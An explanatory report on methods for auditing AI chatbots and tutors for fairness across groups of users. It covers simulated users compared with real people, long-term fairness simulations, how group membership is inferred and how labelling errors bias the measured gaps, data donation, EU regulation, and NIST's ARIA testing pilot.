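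Students in the comparison group may also use AI. Students at Maryland could use other chatbots, so the trial mostly measured the effect of adding one more. This can distort comparisons between groups of students. If richer students already pay for a good chatbot, a free tutor may help poorer students more because they had less help to begin with, even if it teaches both groups equally well.

A trial can show that one group gained less without showing why. In Sierra Leone, weaker pupils might have received worse explanations from Gemini, or let a stronger partner do most of the work. Google and Fab AI had records of 7,421 conversations but could not match them to individual test scores, because pupils shared devices and different pairs used the same device in different lessons.

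## Can simulated users stand in for real ones?

A trial exposes real people to a product's flaws and can't start until the product is nearly ready. Simulated users avoid both problems. A company can run thousands of simulated conversations before release, repeat them after every update, and have a program play someone in distress. Simulation is also much cheaper than recruiting people. Members of chatbot and mentoring teams were already asking for such tests in the 2019 interviews.

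A typical test is a loop:

1. The auditor gives a task, such as exchanging a keyboard, to the user model, which is the language model that plays the customer.
2. The user model writes a message to the system under audit.
3. The system replies, and may also act, for example by changing an order.
4. The user model reads the reply and writes again, until one side ends the conversation.
5. A program or a judge model scores the outcome.

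A fairness score from simulated users depends on how those users are modelled as well as on the system. EduFair-Bench, for instance, gave every tutor the same simulated pupil, so it could not show how pupils from different backgrounds would have responded.

### People and a program on the same tasks

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people and a simulated user do the same tasks with the same system. The tasks came from τ-bench, a set of customer-service problems in which an AI agent can look up and change orders at a made-up shop. In one task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a clickier one and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard exists, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent succeeds if the shop's database ends up exactly right and its replies include all the information the task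 calls for.

The researchers first ran each retail task five times, with GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by the number of successful runs, from zero to five, and picked three tasks from each level. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in four of the 18 tasks each, with GPT-4o still as the agent.

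The American participants were either white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age groups. The participants from the other countries were all aged 18 to 34. Most of the nine groups had about 40 people.

The agent succeeded in 50% of the simulated conversations and 45.2% of those with Americans. That looks like a fairly good match, but the averages hide larger errors in opposite directions. To measure these, Seshadri and colleagues used a calibration error. If the agent's success rate at difficulty level *i* is *h<sub>i</sub>* with people and *s<sub>i</sub>* with the simulated user, and a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the human conversations were at that level, the calibration error is

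the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>* × |*h<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*| over all the levels.

The table works this out for two of the six levels, giving them equal weight.

| Difficulty level | Success with the simulated user | Success with Americans | Difference, ignoring its sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 points |
| Moderate | 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 points |
| Average | 30% | 34.9% | 25.9 points |

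The average success rates differ by only 5 points, but the calibration error is 25.9. Over all six levels it is 15.1.

Some of that error comes from the method. The researchers sorted the tasks using the same five runs that supplied the simulated success rates. If an agent succeeds at a task one time in five on average, it will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup> is 0.33), and the task will count as impossible. A second set of runs with the same simulated user would probably have a higher success rate. The calibration error would therefore be above zero even if people behaved exactly like the program. This doesn't explain the differences between groups of people, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated runs.

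### Least accurate for the people who matter most

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
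| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point gap in success between the two American groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap was about 8 points among people under 35 and nearly 19 among those aged 55 and over, although the oldest group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences in success between countries were not significant.

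With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version. The study can't show why, because the researchers selected participants by race and dialect together. The audit of Rufus did isolate the wording by rewriting the same questions in several dialects, but it involved no real speakers.

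An auditor who had only the simulated conversations would report that the agent succeeds half the time. That figure is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the auditor would have no sign of the error. The simulated user is least accurate for a group that a fairness audit most needs to represent.

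Simulating each group separately solves this only if the simulations are equally accurate. If they overstate success by *e*<sub>A</sub> for group A and *e*<sub>B</sub> for group B, the estimated gap is off by *e*<sub>A</sub> − *e*<sub>B</sub>. Errors of 10 points in both groups cancel out, but errors of 2 and 8 points can create a false 6-point gap or hide a real one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about simulated experiments in general. It cites a demonstration by Egami and colleagues (2024) in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet the 95% confidence intervals calculated from them contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

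### Trying to make the program more realistic

Seshadri and colleagues tried giving the user model an identity, for example "Your name is Ramesh and you are from Mumbai, India." The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, hardly changed for Nigerians and rose by 8.6 points for Kenyans.

The simulated user also wrote words like "please" and "thank you" in 39% of its messages, compared with 20% for people. Telling it to be less polite lowered the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. But 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level in the new runs, so some of these changes may be noise.

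The choice of user model also affects the results. On all 115 retail tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that upgraded its user model between two audits could report a 9-point improvement without changing its product.

Simulated conversations can also lead engineers to fix the wrong problem. The researchers read 45 failed simulated conversations and 45 failed human ones, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. The human conversations usually failed because of something the customer did, such as misunderstanding the task or leaving out part of it. A good agent might catch such mistakes, but a team that tested only with simulated users would rarely see them.

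*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with newer models in a larger comparison. It tested 31 simulated users against 451 people on 165 retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. People wrote short messages, held back details and lost their temper ("This is ridiculous"), while simulated users tended to be polite and supply everything at once. More capable models did not reliably make more realistic users.

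Zhou and colleagues also found that when τ-bench's automatic scoring marked a conversation as a failure, people considered it successful 70.6% of the time. Seshadri and colleagues used the same kind of scoring, so their participants may have been more satisfied than the success rates suggest. Both studies paid people to act out written instructions, and customers with their own money at stake might behave differently.

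### Simulated students

A tutor spends much of its time responding to mistakes, so a simulated pupil has to make realistic ones. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tested this on about 1,900 real online chats between maths tutors and middle-school pupils. At each point in a chat, a model wrote the pupil's next message, and the researchers compared it with the pupil's actual message.

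Some models received only instructions. Others were small models that the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, on real chats. The table gives three of the seven measures.

| How often the model matched the pupil | GPT-4.1, simple instructions | GPT-5 mini, told how it would be scored | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of message, such as an answer or a question | 50.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
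| Right or wrong when the pupil was | 59.3% | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Same mistake, when the pupil made one | 2.2% | 0.9% | 5.3% |

The models that received only instructions did slightly better on the second measure, mainly because both they and the pupils usually answered correctly. They were poor at reproducing the pupils' mistakes. Even when GPT-4.1 received a summary of how the pupil had behaved in that same chat, it reproduced the mistake only 19% of the time.

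This test is harder than an audit requires. No model could match every message, because a real pupil might make a different mistake on another day. An auditor mainly needs a realistic mixture of pupils and mistakes. The fine-tuned models also came closer to the real mixture of messages, but they wrote in much the same way for every pupil, whereas some real pupils wrote at length and others sounded helpless. Scarlatos and colleagues warn that simulated students may be less realistic for underrepresented groups, and recommend testing them across demographic groups before using them in schools.

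In *How Real Is AI Tutoring?*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared whole lessons between real people with simulated ones. They recorded 49 online maths dialogues between university volunteers and fifth-grade pupils in China, then had GPT-4o play both tutor and pupil on the same problems. The table gives each behaviour's average share of everything the researchers coded.

| Behaviour | Real lessons | Simulated lessons |
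|---|---|---|
| Tutor asks a question | 33.9% | 30.2% |
| Tutor explains something | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| Pupil gives a factual answer | 17.8% | 8.3% |
| Pupil gives a simple reply, such as "okay" | 14.7% | 22.3% |

Real lessons centred on questions and answers, while simulated lessons were mostly explanation from the tutor and agreement from the pupil. The volunteer tutors had been trained to teach by asking questions, so they may have asked more than most tutors do. In the simulations, GPT-4o played both tutor and pupil, and the pupil may have said "okay" so often because the tutor gave it little to answer.

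The instructed models in the first study wrote too few simple acknowledgements, while the simulated pupil in the second wrote too many. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to check each simulated pupil against real ones.

### Fair at each step, unfair over time

Some simulations don't need to imitate how people write, because they model how a product can change its users over months or years and how those changes affect what it does next. If a voice assistant understands one accent poorly, for instance, people with that accent may stop using it, leaving it with fewer recordings of that accent to learn from.

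D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness is not static*, studied such feedback with simple rules instead of language models. One of their simulations extended a lending model from *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2019) over many rounds. In it, a bank lends to two groups, one of which starts with lower credit scores. Borrowers' scores rise when they repay and fall when they default.

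*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) compares two versions of a simulated bank that lends to two groups. One maximises profit. The other must also approve the same share of reliable applicants in both groups, which is one of the two conditions of equalized odds. To satisfy this rule, the second bank sometimes accepted lower credit scores from the disadvantaged group. That group received many more loans, but more of the loans went to people who defaulted, so the gap in credit scores grew wider than it did with the profit-maximising bank. Whether the rule helped the group depends on whether one counts loans or credit scores.

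The rule also failed to equalize the two groups' approval rates for reliable applicants over the whole simulation, even though the bank met that standard in every round. The invented numbers below show how this can happen.

| Reliable applicants approved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Year 2 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| Both years | 82 of 100 (82%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |

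The bank treated the groups alike each year, but most of group B applied in the year when the bank was strict. A tutor could produce the same pattern if it recognised correct answers equally often for two groups each term, but one group did most of its work in a term when the tutor missed many correct answers.

*Fair ranking* (2022) recommends similar simulations for search and recommendation because the usual metrics describe only a single moment. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) presents a model suggesting that reaching parity once is not enough, since chance can push groups apart again and a very small advantage for one group can create a lasting gap.

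These simulations are good at showing that a rule can backfire but poor at predicting whether it will, because their designers have to make assumptions about the conditions in which it operates, including how far one default lowers a score. *FairSense* (2025), a more recent tool of this kind, describes its results as a "what-if" analysis that is only as valid as its model of the environment.

### Should a program take a person's place?

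In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing people with simulated users would be a mistake even if the simulations were perfectly accurate. They reviewed 16 papers and products that proposed or tested doing this. Fourteen mentioned speed, eight lower costs, eight more diverse data, and six protecting people from harm.

Agnew and colleagues take these motives seriously but note that participants do more than supply data. They can refuse to take part, object to the questions or report unethical conduct to a regulator. They can also change a project's goals, as participants in the credit study did when they invented their own definitions of fairness. A simulated applicant has no stake in the result. The argument about diversity is the most awkward for a fairness audit, because a company would be responding to a group's exclusion by imitating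 its members instead of inviting them. The qualitative researchers interviewed for *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024) raised similar concerns about consent and losing communities' own perspectives.

Simulated users may also imitate real ones poorly. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. It found that the models could misrepresent groups and make their members seem more alike than they are.

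Defenders of simulation can reply that auditors could use simulated users to look for possible problems, then test the most important ones with real users. This works best for faults that are obvious once found. If a chatbot insults a simulated user, it has still produced an insult, and engineers can start fixing the problem. Auditors still need real users to show how often it happens and whom it affects.

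The reply is weaker for subtle differences between groups. Hullman and colleagues report that Cui and colleagues (2025) had models simulate 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose an auditor has 100 suspected problems, of which ten are real. At those rates, simulation would flag about 83 of them, including eight of the real ones, so the auditor would save little work and miss two real problems. Those are the highest rates for any model, and they come from psychology experiments rather than chatbot audits. Still, the example shows why an auditor should also test some of the unflagged cases with real people.

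Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. An auditor can also use the human results to correct the simulated ones:

corrected rate = simulated rate on all tasks + (human rate − simulated rate on the shared tasks)

An agent might succeed in 50% of a large set of simulated conversations. If, on a smaller shared set, it succeeds 52% of the time with the simulated user and 41% of the time with people, its corrected success rate is 39%.

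Combining the two kinds of data has so far reduced the need for human data only modestly. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska and colleagues (2025) added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones and gained at most the equivalent of 1,275 more human decisions. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) also recommends calibrating against people first, but says that this does not remove the need for human data. A fairness audit needs a separate correction for each group. A correction based on speakers of Standard American English would have changed the 50% in Seshadri and colleagues' study by less than a percentage point, leaving the estimate for speakers of African American Vernacular English about 11 points too high.

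## Where do auditors get data on groups, and access to the system?

Auditors can correct their results separately for each group only if they know which group each user belongs to. Paired tests avoid this problem because the auditor invents the user and chooses the name or dialect. Trials and studies of search logs involve real people, and companies often don't know their race, age or disabilities. Product teams were already complaining about this in 2019.

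### Why the data is missing or off limits

A search engine or chatbot works without data on which groups its users belong to, and many people use one without an account. Companies may ask for a date of birth when people sign up but rarely ask about disabilities.

The law can also restrict data on groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that American credit card companies and car lenders must show that they don't discriminate by race, yet generally can't ask applicants their race. EU data protection law treats race, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or sex, as special categories of data, which companies may use only on limited grounds, such as a person's explicit consent.

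In July 2026 the EU made it easier to use such data to look for bias. The AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, had given special permission only to the makers of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) extends that permission to the makers of other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The data must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or other serious harm. The extension doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

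Several of its conditions matter for audits. The company must be unable to find and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic data. A chatbot maker that can find a bias by testing with invented names would have trouble justifying the use of real users' ethnicity. It could argue, though, that invented users can't show whether people got the help they needed. The company can't pass the data to anyone else, so an outside auditor would need some other legal basis. The company must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so it might have to collect everything again after the next update.

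Schools often know which pupils have a disability or are still learning the language. They collected this information to teach and support children, who usually can't consent to other uses. In the US, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act generally requires a parent's consent before a school discloses identifiable records. An exception lets schools share records with contractors, but only for the purpose the school has authorised, so a company may be allowed to use the data for lessons but not for research. The auditor needs to know which groups pupils belong to, but the tutor may not. Language models gave different feedback on the same essay when they had a label for the pupil, which is a good reason to keep these records from the tutor.

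### Four ways to find out

| Method | What the auditor gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask users | Each person's own answer | Some people won't reply |
| Infer from names and addresses | A guess about each person | Wrong guesses distort the gap |
| Use figures for an area | The make-up of each neighbourhood or school | Places differ in other ways too |
| Analyse encrypted answers | Totals for each group | People still have to answer |

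Asking users which groups they belong to is usually the most accurate method, and a sample of users is enough. But the users who reply may not be representative. If most pupils with dyslexia have quit a tutor out of frustration, a survey inside the tutor will mainly reach the dyslexic pupils who like it. Drawing the sample from everyone who ever signed up would help.

People may be more willing to say which group they belong to if nobody can read their individual replies. Suppose a company wants to know how many of three dissatisfied users belong to group B. Each user's device codes the answer as 1 for group B and 0 for anyone else. It then splits the answer into two numbers that add up to it, where sums wrap around at 100 so that 100 counts as 0 and 101 as 1, and sends one number to each of two independent organisations.

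| User | Answer | First organisation receives | Second organisation receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| 2 | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total on the clock | 2 | 24 | 78 |

Each organisation sees only random-looking numbers, but the totals, 24 and 78, add up to 102, or 2 on the clock. Doing the same for satisfied users gives the auditor a satisfaction rate for each group. The protection fails if the organisations share their individual numbers with each other. Totals can also reveal information about individuals when there are very few users, so the auditor should set a minimum group size.

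When auditors can't ask people which group they belong to, they often infer it. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial make-up of the person's neighbourhood. A US regulator used it in a case in which a car lender paid $98 million. The method would be harder to use on a chatbot whose users give a first name but no address.

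### What random errors do to a gap

Suppose an auditor compares how often a product works for groups A and B, whose true success rates are *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>. Of the people the auditor labels A, a share *a* really belong to A, and of those labelled B, a share *b* really belong to B. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, mislabelled people succeed as often as everyone else in their true group. The auditor will then observe

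rate for label A = *ar*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *a*)*r*<sub>B</sub>

rate for label B = *br*<sub>B</sub> + (1 − *b*)*r*<sub>A</sub>

Subtracting the second from the first gives

observed gap = (*a* + *b* − 1) × true gap

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.7, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. The auditor can recover the 10 by dividing by 0.6, but this also widens a margin of error of 3 points either way to 5. Without the correction, finding no gap between inferred groups is weak evidence that a product is fair.

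The auditor has to estimate *a* and *b* from people whose group is known, and do so separately for each product, because the values depend on the mix of users. Suppose a program correctly labels 90% of the people in each group. In a product with equal numbers of A and B, both *a* and *b* are 0.9, and a 10-point gap appears as 8 points. If only 10% of users belong to B and the program is just as accurate, half of the people it labels B belong to A, and the same gap appears as 4.9 points.

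### Errors that enlarge or reverse a gap

When auditors guess people's group from where they live, their errors are often related to the outcome. Chen and colleagues imagine two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 people from group A and 30 from B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. A lender approves everybody in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% for A and 30% for B.

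An auditor who labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood A and everyone in the poor one B finds loan rates of 100% and 0%. The true gap of 40 points appears as 100, because the members of B who got loans are exactly those the auditor counted as A. The correction for random errors makes the estimate worse, since *a* and *b* are both 0.7 and dividing by 0.4 gives an impossible gap of 250 points. With milder errors, the corrected gap could be just as wrong but look plausible.

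The gap between groups can also reverse. In this invented example, an auditor labels pupils by school district to check whether a tutor helps groups A and B equally.

| Pupils who pass a test after using the tutor | District with mostly A pupils | District with mostly B pupils | Both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 42 of 70 (60%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |
| Group B | 9 of 30 (30%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
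| Everyone | 51 of 100 (51%) | 59 of 100 (59%) | 110 of 200 (55%) |

Group B is 22 points behind overall and 30 points behind within each district. But pupils in the second district do better in general, perhaps because its classes are smaller, so the auditor sees 51% for "A" and 59% for "B" and concludes that B is 8 points ahead.

Chen and colleagues propose using weights instead of labels. Someone from a neighbourhood where 70% of people belong to A counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B. The table compares the two methods on their lending example, a second example of theirs where the lender favours B among people with similar incomes, and the tutor. A positive gap means A does better.

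| | True gap | Gap with labels | Gap with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender who considers only the neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Lender who favours B at each income level | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Tutor | 22 | −8 | −3 |

The weights give the right answer if people from A and B in the same neighbourhood have the same average outcome. This condition is awkward for a fairness audit, which often tests whether similar people get different treatment.

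Chen and colleagues also tried both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' stated race. Labels based on neighbourhood overstated the gaps between white and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weights understated them. Labelling only the people whose race was at least 90% certain left out 63% of applicants and made the overstatement worse. The true gaps lay between the two methods' estimates here, but an auditor can't rely on that, since both estimates are too low in the tutor example.

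*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses another approach, quantification, which estimates how many people in a set belong to a group without deciding which people do. An auditor can calculate group B's satisfaction rate from estimates of B's share of the satisfied users and of the dissatisfied users. This avoids storing a sensitive guess about each person, but somebody still has to check the estimates against what people say about their own group membership. Asking even a few hundred satisfied and dissatisfied users would also show whether labelling errors are related to satisfaction.

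### What companies, outsiders and volunteers can see

The auditor also has to know what the product did for these people, and that depends on who is doing the audit.

| | The company | Outsiders with test accounts | Volunteers who donate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions and choice of model | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| What real users asked and received | Yes | No | Yes, for the volunteers |
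| What users did next | Inside the product | No | Sometimes on other sites too |
| Users' groups | Often unknown | The auditor invents them | The auditor can ask |
| Repeating a request with one change | Yes | Yes | Only if the software does it |

Companies have the most data and access, but they decide what to publish. Outsiders can test a finished product, or a copy of it, without permission, but they can't find out how well it works for ordinary users. Data donation fills part of that gap. Volunteers either download their own records and hand them over, or install software that records what appears on their screens.

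AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that investigates automated systems, ran such a project with computer scientists before Germany's 2017 general election. More than 4,000 people installed a browser plug-in that searched Google for the same 16 politicians and parties at set times each day and sent back the results. Most people saw much the same links. Results for parties varied more, largely because Google included pages from local branches.

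Everyone's browser searched for the same words at the same time, so the differences in results couldn't come from differences in what people had asked, which had been the main difficulty in the Bing audit. But the project looked for personalisation in general and did not compare groups, such as women and men. People who volunteer to audit Google are also unlikely to be typical. The Pew study of AI Overviews instead recorded people's ordinary searches, which is more realistic but makes it harder to find two people who asked the same thing.

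Donated chatbot conversations would be more revealing but harder to collect, because they can contain medical details or other people's secrets. Volunteers may also leave out the chats that went worst.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, a status Google Search and Bing already had. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that can respond to questions by searching the web, among other things. OpenAI has until about the end of December 2026 to comply.

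ChatGPT's search function is therefore covered, but it is unclear how far the rules apply to the rest of ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision as covering information retrieval but not chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the question is open. OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", and they argue that the chat function could count as one. The 159.1 million European users that OpenAI declared are only those who use search.

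For an auditor, the boundary could fall in the middle of a conversation. Someone might ask which benefits they can claim and get a fair answer based on a web search, then ask a follow-up question and get an unfair answer that the model gave without searching.

The Act covers more than the model. Companies must assess risks from the design, functioning and use of their services, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, and pay for an independent audit every year. But the Act doesn't specify a test, so a company could probably write a risk assessment without measuring whether different groups of users get equally good answers.

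Outside researchers may get further, because once a national regulator has vetted them, they can request internal data for research on these risks or on what the company is doing about them. Unvetted researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on the service, which probably won't help much with private chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take clicks away from news sites. That audit examines publishers' exposure, but a researcher could use the same route to study groups of users if the company knows who is in them.

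Researchers had withdrawn six of the eight applications for vetted access that Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). That is discouraging, but the detailed rules for such access had taken effect only that October, and Ireland's regulator, not Germany's, works with the Commission on ChatGPT.

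### European rules for tutors

The AI Act regulates some educational software more strictly than general chatbots. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, classes systems that may determine someone's access to education or career as high-risk, such as those that score exams. The Act's list also includes systems that evaluate what pupils have learned, even if the results are used only to steer what they learn next. That seems to describe an adaptive tutor that marks answers and chooses exercises. A general chatbot that a pupil uses for homework may fall outside the list, because the classification depends on the maker's intended use.

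These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They are now due to apply to education systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out by that update. A separate ban on systems that infer pupils' emotions in schools has applied since February 2025.

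When the rules start, makers of high-risk tutors will have to manage risks, test the system and monitor it after release. Those duties cover the whole system, but the specific duty to look for bias concerns the data used to train and test it. A company could check that data carefully and still not know whether one group of pupils learns less from the tutor, and the Act doesn't require a trial to find out.

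### The American pilot with three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried a more direct approach in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, or ARIA. It combines three kinds of test:

- **Model testing** uses a fixed set of questions.
- **Red teaming** asks people to make the system break its rules.
- **Field testing** asks people to use the system for an ordinary purpose until they have what they need.

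Schwartz and colleagues, several of whom helped plan ARIA, explain that an evaluation needs red teaming, which can find a failure, and field testing, which can show how common that failure is in regular use.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, plan a meal around someone's diet, or plan a trip. Trained annotators judged the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk. Each column is a different application and task, so scores are comparable only within a column.

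| | Trip planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Model testing alone would have made the trip planner look nearly risk-free and the meal planner much riskier than it was in ordinary use. But the fixed tests had only eight questions for the meal planner and five for the trip planner, so different questions might have changed the results.

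The field testers and the annotators also disagreed. For the television guide, the field testers' answers gave a risk score of 5.00, while the annotators' judgements of the field tests gave 3.58. For the meal planner, the testers' score was the lower one, at 2.03 compared with 3.56 from the annotators. An audit that relied on only one group would have missed either what users thought or what they had failed to notice.

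ARIA produces evidence about the whole interaction, but companies take part voluntarily. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is not a certification programme.

The pilot is also only a loose test of fairness. NIST chose the meal planner partly as a stand-in for harmful bias, reasoning that a system that ignores a nut allergy fails to adapt to its user. The example scores measure whether the applications were valid and reliable. In its plans for field testing, NIST said the results could reveal "for whom" an interaction was helpful or harmful, but the example scores are not broken down by the testers' age, sex, race or disability.
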